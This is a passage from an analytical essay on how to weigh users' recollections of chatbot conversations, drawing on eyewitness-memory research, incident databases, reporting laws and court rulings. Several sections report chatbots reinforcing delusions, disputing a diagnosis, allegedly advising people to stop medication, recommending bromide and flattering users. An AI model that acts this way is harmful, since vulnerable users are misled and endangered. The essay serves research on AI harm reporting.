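Asking users to describe a conversation before they open the log is useful, even though the log is much better evidence of what the chatbot said. Once people have read the log, nobody can find out what they remembered without it, and that matters whenever part of the record is missing. Suppose a woman has two conversations about her antidepressant and deletes one. If her unaided account of the surviving chat matches the log closely, there is more reason to trust her memory of the deleted one.

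Her account can also help show how she understood the advice. If she remembers being told she could stop, but the log includes a suggestion to see her doctor first, she may have missed the suggestion when reading or forgotten it since. An account from the same evening would make the first explanation more likely.

Early recall may also slow forgetting. *Retention interval and eyewitness memory for events and personal identifying attributes* (1998) tested people's memory of an encounter with a stranger. People recalled fewer correct facts as time passed, but a single attempt at recall prevented further loss. Notes made soon after a conversation also help people remember it. Both findings are reasons to take the user's account before an export arrives.

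Recalling a conversation before rereading it can be hard on the user, though. Someone who went through a suicidal crisis or a delusion has to tell the story and then see it again on the screen. Context reinstatement may make this worse, because it deliberately takes people back to how they felt. An interviewer can leave that step out, let the user bring someone for support, or postpone the log review while keeping the file safe. An opponent may also use honest mistakes in the first account to call the user a liar, so the record should state that the user gave that account from memory, at the interviewer's request.

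Trained interviewers cost money too, and a company or regulator with thousands of complaints can't interview each person for two hours. A written form is a reasonable compromise. The Stanford-led project SPIRALS, which studies harm from chatbot conversations, already invites people to share their experience and, if they wish, their transcripts. Such a project could ask people to write a paragraph from memory before they upload a transcript, at almost no extra cost.

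In an emergency the order should be reversed. A doctor whose patient has just swallowed something on a chatbot's advice should read the conversation on the patient's phone at once. For a minor complaint with a complete log, an unaided account probably isn't worth the trouble. Unaided accounts are most useful in lawsuits, in research, and in cases with gaps in the record.

### Does a confident user deserve more trust?

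Psychologists have debated how well a witness's confidence indicates accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from police line-ups, in which a witness looks at a suspect alongside at least five similar-looking people whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that many courts had become too dismissive of confidence. In the studies they reviewed, adults who were highly confident in identifying a suspect were usually right, provided that the conditions were "pristine": a first test of uncontaminated memory, a fair line-up, no influence from the officer, and a statement of confidence taken immediately.

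Wixted and Wells illustrate the importance of the first test with the case of Ronald Cotton. When Jennifer Thompson first picked out his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and said, "I think this is the guy." The police then encouraged her, and her confidence grew. In court in 1985, she confidently identified him as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells treat low confidence at the first test as a serious warning, however certain the witness later becomes.

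In *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, Wixted, Mickes and Fisher extended the argument from line-ups to what witnesses recall in police interviews. If they are right, a user who is sure, in a careful first interview, of what a chatbot advised deserves a good deal of trust.

Critics such as Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, agree that low initial confidence can be a red flag, but think that supporters have overstated how reliable high confidence is. Supporters had claimed that the witnesses in DNA exoneration cases were nearly always unsure at first. Garrett had obtained trial records for 161 of those cases, and witnesses in only 34 testified that they had been uncertain at first. For many of the others, the witness's initial confidence is unknown. Berkowitz and colleagues also cite research in which people who were poor at recognising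 faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

Their other objection is that something may contaminate a memory before the first official test. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, by Wade, Nash and Lindsay, makes the same point, noting that witnesses often talk to each other before anyone interviews them. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher's reply to critics, *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory was Not the Problem*, argues that poor procedures don't automatically make a memory unreliable. That is true, but an interviewer still can't tell which confident witnesses to believe. If a chatbot user has already spoken to a husband, a support group and a journalist, a later interview is far from a pristine first test of the user's memory.

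Even a user who has told nobody about the conversation has to recall sentences, which they could get wrong in any number of ways, whereas a witness at a line-up only has to recognise one face from a short list. The user may also be confident about the gist rather than the exact words. A woman who is certain that the chatbot discussed stopping her tablets can easily sound just as certain that it wrote "you should stop".

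Researchers have studied confidence in recall much less. Wade and colleagues say there is little evidence on how and when to measure it in narrative accounts. They cite a study of a real supermarket robbery in which about 10% of the details that witnesses reported with "absolute certainty" were wrong. That error rate is low enough to make confidence useful, but a dispute over chatbot advice may depend on a single detail.

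Delay further weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. Spearing and Wade showed 611 adults a video of a mock crime and questioned them immediately, a week later or a month later (*Long Retention Intervals Impair the Confidence-Accuracy Relationship for Eyewitness Recall*, 2021). After a month, they were less accurate, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Confidence about who supplied an idea may be an even poorer guide, since people who worked with a chatbot were often sure of wrong answers within a week.

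An interviewer should ask how confident the user is and write down the answer in the user's own words. It seems not to matter whether the question comes during the interview or afterwards. The University of Warwick's *Providing Eyewitness Confidence Judgements During Versus After Eyewitness Interviews* reports that the timing made no difference to how well confidence tracked accuracy. "I think it said that" in a first account is a good reason for caution, but "I'm absolutely certain" a month later, after several retellings, adds only a little support to the report.

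### Detail, consistency and quotations

The amount of detail in an account depends partly on the interview method, so details are valuable mainly when someone can check them. For example, the log can confirm a user's memory that the answer came in a table, and a ticket can confirm that they were on a train at the time.

Consistency is more informative, though mostly as a way to spot unreliable reports. Stanley and Benjamin (2016) found that details people reported in one telling but not another were more likely to be wrong. People whose accounts varied more were also less accurate in the details they repeated. An interviewer who hears "it told me to stop" in March and "it said some people stop" in May should therefore trust both versions less.

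A person's account may stay consistent simply because they have repeated it often. Wade and colleagues describe research in which people grew more confident in false memories as repetition made the memories richer and more coherent. Agreement between an early message and a later interview is therefore better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two late interviews.

Quotations deserve particular caution because people often use direct speech to convey what someone meant, and they may not notice that they composed the sentence themselves. A user who says, "It wrote, 'You can safely stop today,'" may be paraphrasing. John Dean quoted Nixon fluently but got the words wrong. Plausible chatbot quotations are especially easy to invent, because regular users know how a chatbot's answers tend to sound.

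People remember some exact wording. In Hjelmquist (1984), people could tell exact transcriptions of a conversation from paraphrases. But recognising a sentence is much easier than producing it, and a user giving an account has to produce it. If a long quotation matches the log word for word, the user most likely reread or copied the answer. The quotation would still be accurate, but it would be poor evidence of how well the user remembers anything else.

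The interviewer can ask, "Are those the exact words, or is that what it meant?" If the user is unsure, the interviewer should record the sentence as a paraphrase. The interviewer can also search the export for a distinctive phrase and a few likely variants.

### Working out how likely a report is to be true

None of these signs settles a case alone. Bayes' rule provides a way to combine them. It starts with the odds that something happened and multiplies them by how much likelier each piece of evidence is if it did happen than if it didn't:

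$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if it happened})}{P(\text{evidence if it did not})}$$

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A man reports that a chatbot recommended bromide as a replacement for table salt in food. The claim needs to be this specific, because "the chatbot mentioned bromide" is a different claim with a much higher starting probability. Suppose that 1% of people who ask about replacing salt receive such a recommendation, and that a person is 100 times likelier to report one if they received it. Then

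$$\frac{1}{99} \times 100 = \frac{100}{99},$$

which is a probability of about 50%.

Even when people rarely make false reports, about half of all reports can be false if few people received the recommendation. Suppose 10,000 people ask, and 100 receive the recommendation while 9,900 don't. If half of the first group report it, there are 50 true reports. If only 0.5% of the second group wrongly report it, there are about 50 false ones.

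Now suppose that news coverage of a similar case makes false reports five times as common, for example through the misinformation effect. There are still 50 true reports, but about 250 false ones. The factor falls from 100 to 20, and the probability that the man is right falls to about 17%. Publicity might also encourage people with true stories to come forward. If it doubled the number of true reports, the probability would be about 29%.

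A DNA test involves the same kind of calculation. If one unrelated person in 100 would match a sample by chance, a match multiplies the odds by about 100. Wixted and colleagues compare a witness's first statement of confidence to this chance of a random match. The comparison helps, but a laboratory can calculate how often strangers' DNA will match, while nobody has measured how often chatbot users make false reports. The factors of 100 and 20 could therefore be far too high or too low. Anyone who uses this method on a real case should try several values and check whether the conclusion changes.

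Replays help set the starting odds. If investigators put the man's question to the same model and it recommended bromide in food in 60% of runs, they should start from 60% instead of 1%. Even with the lower factor of 20, his report would then be about 97% likely to be true. If the answer appeared once in 3,000 runs, his report would be less than 1% likely to be true. With no matches in 300 runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, so his report could be up to about 17% likely to be true. These figures depend on how closely the replay matched his conversation.

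Other evidence enters as further factors. The table continues the example from the man's report after the publicity, again with invented values.

| Evidence | Factor | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1% |
| His report, after the publicity | 20 | 17% |
| A message to his sister on the day of the chat, before the publicity | 5 | 50% |
| An order for bromide the next morning | 2 | 67% |
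| His wife, who read the answer on his screen | 10 | 95% |

The message gets a factor of five because the news coverage can't have inspired it. This factor cancels the effect of the publicity and returns the probability to 50%. A larger one would be hard to justify because he could still have misread the answer.

The order adds less because he would also have bought bromide if he had found the idea on a website. Its timing matters most, since a purchase the morning after the chat fits his story better than one three weeks later. His blood test can't show where the idea came from, so its factor would be close to one.

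Each factor has to measure what a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already counted. If the man's wife read the answer herself and described it separately, she is close to an independent witness. If they have discussed it for months, some of her memory may come from him, and a factor of two might be fairer, which would give 80% instead of 95%. If she never saw the screen and knows only what he told her, she adds almost nothing, and the probability stays at about 67%.

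## What can a collection of reports show about harm from deployed models?

People who compile hundreds of reports can rarely ask to see the chat logs, as an interviewer could with a single user, and many of the reports reach them through journalists or relatives. Their collections can still alert companies and regulators to a kind of harm that nobody had noticed. They are much less useful for estimating how common a harm is, because users forget or misattribute advice and most people who come to harm never report it.

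### How reports reach the public

The AI Incident Database, which has an entry on the bromism case, relies mainly on published sources such as news stories. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 third-party reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records public allegations and doesn't independently adjudicate every claim. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For chatbot advice, the answer often depends on what users remember about why they acted.

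Because the database records harm, a wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify as an incident. The database therefore can't show how often chatbots give dangerous advice or how often people ignore it.

The guide tells editors to prefer primary documents, such as court filings and official reports, and ranks first-hand social media posts last. But a document's type doesn't reliably show whether anyone has seen the log. A lawsuit may only repeat what the plaintiff remembers, while a social media post may link to the conversation. The guide partly allows for this by telling editors to write "allegedly" when describing a pending lawsuit.

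The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles about the same event, and OpenAI models then sort AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated events. Another OpenAI model writes a summary from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

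This process can record research as incidents. In *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), the software labelled a test of five chatbots "a documented case of harm", although the researchers had used simulated scenarios. The monitor also listed the 19-person chat log study as a new incident, titled *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026). Some of the study's participants had already appeared in news stories, so the monitor could have counted them twice. Editors following the AI Incident Database's guide would normally leave both studies out of the incident count.

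People can also complain to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year. Some were about subscriptions or fake websites. Others described a dog that became sick after ChatGPT gave bad feeding instructions, or delusions that the chatbot had encouraged. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details.

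Some complaints are not simply users' memories. In one, a mother in Utah said ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication. The published text refers to her in the third person, so it is probably someone else's summary of what she said about her son's conversations. Another complaint precisely describes 71 exchanges over about 57 minutes and calls itself "admissible testimony from within the system itself". ChatGPT may have written it, in which case it could have taken the details from the log or invented them.

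An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that complaint data help the agency decide where to investigate, but did not say whether the agency was using them to investigate any AI service. By September 2026 the FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer risks (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

Support groups such as the Human Line Project gather reports from people with similar experiences. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how Etienne Brisson came across Allan Brooks on Reddit and recognised his story, because Brisson's uncle had been through something similar. Groups that form this way are good at finding more cases of a known pattern, but people whose experiences don't fit it may never join.

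### What doctors' notes can add

Doctors' notes include some people who would never contact a journalist or regulator. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, reports a search of Danish psychiatric records. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers independently read each note.

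They judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. In 11 of these cases, delusions had worsened. Six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots for things like companionship or learning about their symptoms.

The share of patients harmed by chatbots isn't simply 38 in 54,000, or 0.07%. Doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes mention them only when the subject came up. If just 5% of the patients had used one, that would be 2,700 people, and the notes would have mentioned fewer than one in 20 of them. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot doesn't give a reliable rate either, because staff may have been more likely to write about a chatbot when it seemed to be causing trouble.

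The notes also can't establish that chatbots caused the harm, since these patients might have gotten worse anyway. And staff usually had to rely on what the patient told them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, points out that some patients say that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

### From a conversation to a database entry

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* covers several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced. Its summary mentions "users being told to stop taking their medications". We can trace one case behind the entry through five retellings.

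1. A woman with schizophrenia told her family that ChatGPT had confirmed she didn't have the illness.
2. Her sister told Futurism, a technology news site, what the woman had said and that she had stopped her medication.
3. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) reported that the woman "declared" the bot had told her this, and then stopped her medication.
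4. A colleague of the reporter retold the case under the headline *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds* (2025).
5. The database's editors summarised these articles and two others.

In her published remarks, the sister said that ChatGPT disputed the diagnosis and supported the woman's complaints about side effects. The claim that it told the woman to stop her medication appears in the headline, but not in those remarks. Disputing the diagnosis could be just as dangerous, but a company trying to prevent another case would need to know what its chatbot wrote.

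The editors' summary may still be correct. Futurism had heard other stories of people who stopped medication because an AI told them to, and it cites a New York Times report that ChatGPT had told a man to stop taking his anxiety and sleeping pills. The summary doesn't show which of these cases it is based on.

The same entry has much better evidence for other people. Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) describes extensive chat logs in which a man told Microsoft's Copilot that he had decided not to take his medication. Copilot played along with his delusions and told him it loved him. The article also quotes a man who remembers little of his own ten-day breakdown, so even an honest interview with him could not recover much of the conversation.

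The number of entries in the database is therefore not the number of people harmed. Incident 1106 covers many people in one entry, while the OECD monitor can create several entries from one event. The number of articles attached to an entry is also a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The bromism entry has five articles, but their evidence about what ChatGPT told the patient still depends on one man's account.

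Research findings can also change in retelling. Olsen and colleagues looked for reports "compatible with" harmful consequences. *AI in Healthcare* (2026), a post on Ehud Reiter's blog, described their results as "38 cases where chatbot use caused harm". The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), went further, saying chatbot use had "directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides.

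### What reporting laws require

AI companies often hold the logs, so they could avoid many of these retellings. But the main incident-reporting laws don't require them to attach conversations to their reports.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring and medical devices but usually not general chatbots. A provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, once it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Article 19 also requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but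 these may be technical records rather than full conversations. Article 55 requires companies to track and report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, but it does not specifically require chat logs.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, focuses on much larger dangers. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a chatbot persuaded one man to eat bromide would not normally qualify. Developers must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly.

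*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed systems with different and even conflicting goals. A system for noticing new harms should accept weak evidence, because waiting for a log could delay a warning. A regulator that wants to punish a company needs much stronger evidence. If one system serves both purposes, its staff should at least record which reports come with a log.

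### Lessons from drug and vaccine safety

Medicines regulators have used unverified reports for decades. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports of health problems after vaccination from anyone, whether or not the vaccine caused them. By July 1999 it had received 15 reports of babies who developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, after receiving RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine. Studies that compared babies with and without the condition then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield.

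Fifteen reports justified a closer look because the problem was specific and serious, but they could not show how large the risk was. Researchers needed to know how many babies had received the vaccine and how many would have developed the condition without it.

Most of the early evidence of delusions involving chatbots came from news stories and online forums. Researchers later searched medical records and collected chat logs. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

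Publicity can sharply increase reports of harm even when the danger hasn't changed. *Thyroxine* (2009), by Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, describes what happened after the manufacturer of a thyroid drug in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. The drug had drawn 14 reports of side effects in 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, it drew more than 1,400. Some patients may have reported real symptoms they would otherwise not have mentioned, but the increase doesn't measure how much more harmful the tablets had become.

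Reports about chatbots could rise in the same way. Futurism asked readers to get in touch if they or a loved one had been through a mental health crisis involving AI. Such requests find real cases, but they make reports more common after each article. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Danish records mentioning potentially harmful chatbot use clearly increased over time, but more people were using chatbots during those years, and doctors may also have become more alert to the problem. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes, so its trends reflect media attention and may not follow the amount of harm.

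For the same reasons, the number of reports is a poor way to compare companies. Futurism found that nearly everyone it heard about had mainly used ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, with about 700 million weekly users, so it could have the most reports even if it were safer than its competitors. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating incident counts as safety rates without a sound estimate of how many people were exposed.

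Even that estimate can be hard to get. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which about 25% to 50% of respondents said they used chatbots for mental health. Some of these surveys sampled the general population, while others sampled only people who already used chatbots.

### How recall bias can create a false link

A researcher might try to avoid these problems by asking harmed and unharmed users the same question and comparing their answers. The comparison can still be wrong because of recall bias, a difference in how well the two groups remember or report the same exposure. People who became ill have usually spent more time looking for an explanation, and they may have retold the story often.

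In an invented example, 20% of harmed users and 20% of unharmed users received bad advice, so the advice has no connection with the harm. Among harmed users, 80% of those who received the advice report it, and 5% of those who didn't wrongly say they did. Among unharmed users, the figures are 50% and 1%.

| | Per 1,000 harmed users | Per 1,000 unharmed users |
|---|---|---|
| Received bad advice | 200 | 200 |
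| Received it and report it | 160 | 100 |
| Did not receive it but report it | 40 | 8 |
| Total who report it | 200 (20%) | 108 (10.8%) |

Researchers often compare such groups with an odds ratio. This divides the odds of reporting the advice in one group by the odds in the other, so a result of 1 means there is no link. Here the result is

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.108/0.892} \approx 2.1.$$

Harmed users appear to have about twice the odds of having received bad advice, although the true odds ratio is 1. A larger survey would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

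The harmed group's total happens to be correct because 40 false reports offset 40 true ones that people forgot or left out. Checking that total against the logs would not reveal the bias.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose harmed users are ashamed, or remember the chatbot's idea as their own, so only 40% of those who received bad advice report it, while 1% of those who received none falsely report it. Then 8.8% of harmed users would report bad advice, and the odds ratio would fall to about 0.8, as if bad advice protected people from harm.

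### Why the total is usually too low

False reports add to a collection, but there are usually many more harmed people whose cases never reach it. Suppose 1,000 people come to harm by following a chatbot's suggestion. If 70% still remember the suggestion, 70% of those remember that it came from the chatbot, and 5% of those report it somewhere public, the collection will receive

$$1{,}000 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.05 \approx 25$$

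true reports. Forgetting and misattribution alone remove about half of the cases, before anyone decides whether to complain.

Suppose another million users had no such experience, and one in 100,000 of them files a false report. That adds 10 reports, for a total of about 35. Nearly 30% of the reports would be false, yet the number of people harmed would still be almost 30 times the number of reports. Finding several false reports in a database therefore does not show that the database exaggerates the amount of harm.

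Estimating the total amount of harm from reports is very uncertain. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, reports that Americans aged 60 and over told the FTC they had lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025. The FTC estimated the true losses at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method, so people may have reported between 2.5% and 22% of the money lost. Harm from chatbots may be even harder to estimate, because people who lose savings to a scam usually find out eventually, while users who have forgotten the chatbot's part may never realize it contributed.

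### Evidence that doesn't depend on users' memories

AI companies can search millions of conversations for signs of harm, including conversations their users have forgotten. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI data in which more than a million ChatGPT users showed signs of severe mental distress, a count that no complaint system could produce. But many of these people may have been distressed before they opened ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the logs what most of them did afterwards.

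The company also controls the data. It decides what counts as distress, how to detect it and whether to publish the result. A stricter definition could halve the estimate even if no one falsified data. Independent researchers could check the estimate if a company let them label a random sample of conversations themselves, although users would need strong privacy protection.

Donated logs let researchers read the conversations without relying on a company's labels. Their main weakness is that people choose whether to donate. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that were not in English or were hard to process, such as image files. A donated collection can show in detail how a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not how often this happens among all users.

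Diaries could reduce forgetting without giving researchers access to private chats. Researchers would recruit people before anything had gone wrong and ask them each evening what advice the assistant had given them and whether they had followed it. Entries would still depend on memory, but only over a few hours, and nobody would yet know how the advice turned out. But the routine might make people more careful, and those in crisis might stop writing. Studying rare harms would also require a huge number of participants. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm each year, 100,000 people would have to keep diaries for a year for researchers to expect ten cases.

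Doctors can also watch conversations as they happen. In a study described on Ehud Reiter's blog, physicians monitored 100 patients as they talked to a medical chatbot before an appointment. The physicians didn't have to stop any sessions, but in three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected minor errors. The true rate of sessions that need to be stopped could still be as high as about 3%. Patients may also behave differently when they know a doctor is watching.

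Planned tests can measure how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a set of questions. In the simulated psychosis test, Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer responses. But real users may ask very different questions from the ones researchers choose. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that mental health risks often develop over days or weeks of use, so a chatbot could pass a test of single answers and still contribute to a crisis.

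Doctors' notes would be much more useful if staff asked every patient about chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking which models patients use, how often and for what purpose. The answers would still depend on memory, but researchers would know how many patients had used a chatbot without apparent harm.

### Grading each entry

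Database editors could keep weak reports without giving them the same weight as strong ones. The AI Incident Database already words allegations differently from admissions and official findings. It could also grade each case by how well the evidence establishes what the chatbot wrote.

| Grade | Evidence of what the chatbot wrote | What the case can support |
|---|---|---|
| A | A complete log that an independent examiner has checked | What the user asked, what the chatbot answered and whether it gave a warning |
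| B | A partial log, shared link or screenshot that a named outsider has examined | That the chatbot probably wrote the passage, though not what led to it |
| C | The user's direct account, with support such as an early message or a replay | That the report is plausible enough to investigate and test |
| D | The user's direct account alone | A possible new kind of harm, especially if unconnected people describe it |
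| E | An account passed on by someone who did not see the chat, or a summary with no clear source | A lead to follow up |

When an entry covers several people, editors would need to grade each one separately. In Incident 1106, the man who used Copilot would get a B if the reporters examined his logs themselves, while the woman with schizophrenia would get an E. The bromism case would get a C, because the patient spoke directly to the doctors who published the report and their replay also produced an answer that included bromide.

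Evidence of harm and evidence of its cause should be graded separately, because a case can have strong evidence for one and weak evidence for the other. In the case report on substance-induced psychosis, for example, the patient was clearly ill, but doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors, not the main cause.

Tests, reviews and opinion pieces shouldn't receive a case grade. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert letter as "Case 21" and a literature review as "Case 22", so counting its numbered cases as patients would give the wrong total.

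A low grade would mean that the evidence is weak, not that the report is false. A user whose log the company has deleted could be right and still get a D. If researchers discarded everything below a B, they would mostly study people who had kept their conversations and were willing to share them. It would be better to publish the number of cases at each grade and raise a case's grade when new evidence supports it.

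Editors could also use the grades to check how accurate the weaker reports are. They could pick 100 D-grade cases at random and ask those users to let an examiner read their logs. If all 100 logs were available and 70 supported the user's main claim, the share of all D-grade cases with supporting logs would probably be between about 61% and 79%. In practice, some users would refuse and some logs would be gone, so the editors would have to report how many cases they couldn't check.

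## How are disputes over what a chatbot said decided?

Suppose a man sues a company, claiming that its chatbot told him to stop taking his heart tablets. The company can deny that the chatbot wrote this, admit the words but argue that he pushed the chatbot into them, or argue that he would have stopped anyway. The first two defenses raise attribution disputes, which are disagreements over whether a chatbot said something or whether the idea came from the chatbot or the user. The third raises a question of cause.

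If the log survives, it settles what the chatbot wrote without relying on the man's memory. It also settles much of the argument over who led whom, which is useful because people are poor at remembering whose idea something was and how hard they pressed for it. But the log can't show why he stopped. Only he knows his reasons, so a court needs his testimony about them even if his memory is bad.

### Documents against recollection

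Judges have long had to decide what people said in unrecorded conversations. The best-known English guidance comes from *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013), a claim over negligent investment advice. Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that the best approach in a commercial trial was "to place little if any reliance at all" on witnesses' recollections of conversations. He said judges should rely instead on documents and known or probable facts.

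His reasons came from psychology, and he repeated them in the High Court's *Blue v Ashley* (2017). One was that people wrongly treat a vivid or confident memory as an accurate one. Research on police line-ups now suggests that confidence is a better sign of accuracy than once thought, but only at a first, uncontaminated test. He also thought lawsuits make memory worse. The witness often has a stake in the result, and a lawyer who knows which facts matter usually drafts the statement. The witness then rereads it with other documents months later, and comes to remember the paperwork more than the event.

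*Blue v Ashley* tested this approach because there was no paperwork. Mr Blue, a consultant, claimed that Mike Ashley of the retailer Sports Direct had promised him in a pub that he would get £15 million if he could raise the share price to £8. Ashley didn't remember it. Of the three bankers there, two thought the final figure was £10 million, and the third thought it might have been £8 million.

Leggatt nevertheless accepted Blue's figure of £15 million. One banker remembered suggesting that they double the number, and another remembered Ashley then splitting the difference. Starting from £10 million, doubling gives £20 million and splitting the difference gives £15 million, but no round starting number would end at £10 million. Leggatt rejected Blue's memory of a three-year deadline, because Blue had left it out of a timeline and a letter he wrote in early 2015. So a judge who distrusted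 memory still used it when he had little other evidence, and he checked each detail separately.

Blue still lost, because Leggatt found that nobody could reasonably have taken the offer seriously when everyone was drinking and laughing. A chatbot user could lose for the same reason if the alarming sentence came from a story they had asked for.

Later judges limited *Gestmin*. *Memory and the documentary record in cases involving disputes of fact* (Beeton, 2019) describes a 2019 clinical negligence claim with a disputed documentary record, in which the judge raised concerns about the *Gestmin* approach. The Court of Appeal soon supported him in *Kogan vs Martin* (2019), a case about Julia Kogan, an opera singer who said she had helped her former partner, Nicholas Martin, write the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge had understood *Gestmin* as a warning to place little or no reliance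 on memory, and he relied on the documents to find for Martin.

The appeal judges called this a serious error. They wrote that *Gestmin* laid down no general principle and addressed commercial cases, whereas two people who live together are unlikely to document every exchange of ideas. A court must also consider all the evidence and explain why if it disbelieves someone's sworn account. The judges ordered a retrial, at which Kogan won recognition as a joint author, according to Chambers' *Keystone lawyers win joint authorship retrial over Florence Foster Jenkins screenplay*.

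Kogan's case is a useful guide to disputes about who led whom. The Court of Appeal compared her work with Martin to two people solving a crossword, where it may be easy to say who first spoke the answer but harder to say who contributed to it. The trial judge had relied on an email in which Kogan told Martin the project was "totally your baby". She explained that she had been soothing Martin, who sometimes grew irritated with her suggestions.

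Chat logs can contain equally misleading compliments. Chatbots often flatter their users, so one might write "your plan is brilliant" about a plan it had largely supplied. A lawyer who quoted only that line could make it look as if the user came up with the plan. Reading the whole log would usually correct the mistake, unless the user and the chatbot had developed the plan over hundreds of messages.

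### Early notes can be wrong too

The dispute in *Jaffé -v- Greybull Capital and others* (Cockerill, 2024) was over what a businessman had said at a 2016 meeting about the source of £165 million for Monarch Airlines. One witness had made a note soon after the meeting. Wilberforce Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment on Jaffé v Greybull Capital LLP* reports that the judge found witnesses on both sides honest and dismissed the claim. She found the note "in the critical respect (entirely innocently) inaccurate", according to Mills & Reeve's *The fallibility of human memory and the contemporaneous document “top trump”* (2025).

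She drew on *Judging Truth from Memory*, a lecture in which Popplewell (2023), a senior judge, warned that a person can form a wrong impression at the start and then write it down. A text message that a user sends about a chat that evening has the same weakness, but a chat log doesn't because it contains the actual words.

Mills & Reeve overstate how much people forget when they infer from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century forgetting curve that a note made an hour after a meeting probably omits 66% of the relevant material. Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, which people forget much faster than a conversation they care about. Popplewell was more optimistic, concluding that "generally human memory is remarkably accurate" (quoted in Kingsley Napley, 2025).

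A dispute with a chatbot company differs from all these cases because no employee of the company was there to remember the user's conversation. Five men took part in the pub conversation, and both Kogan and Martin could testify about their work. If the chatbot's log is gone, nobody else can support or contradict the user's account.

### Gist is not a quotation

An Australian judge has gone further than the English judges in using research on gist and verbatim memory. In *Kane's Hire Pty Ltd v Anderson Aviation Australia Pty Ltd* (Jackman, 2023), the buyer of a two-seat aircraft complained that it was heavier than the seller had promised. Mr Kane, who ran the buying company, described conversations from years earlier as if he were reading a script. He said that in one of them he had told the seller he wanted two parachutes. The aircraft came with a single parachute for the whole plane, and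 the judge rejected his account of that conversation.

Lawyers in New South Wales had long written witness statements this way, usually after the phrase "in words to the following effect". At the end of Kane's evidence, the judge asked whether these were the exact words. Kane answered that "it was more like the idea". The judge thought Kane was honestly trying to remember, but found him unreliable and preferred the seller's evidence.

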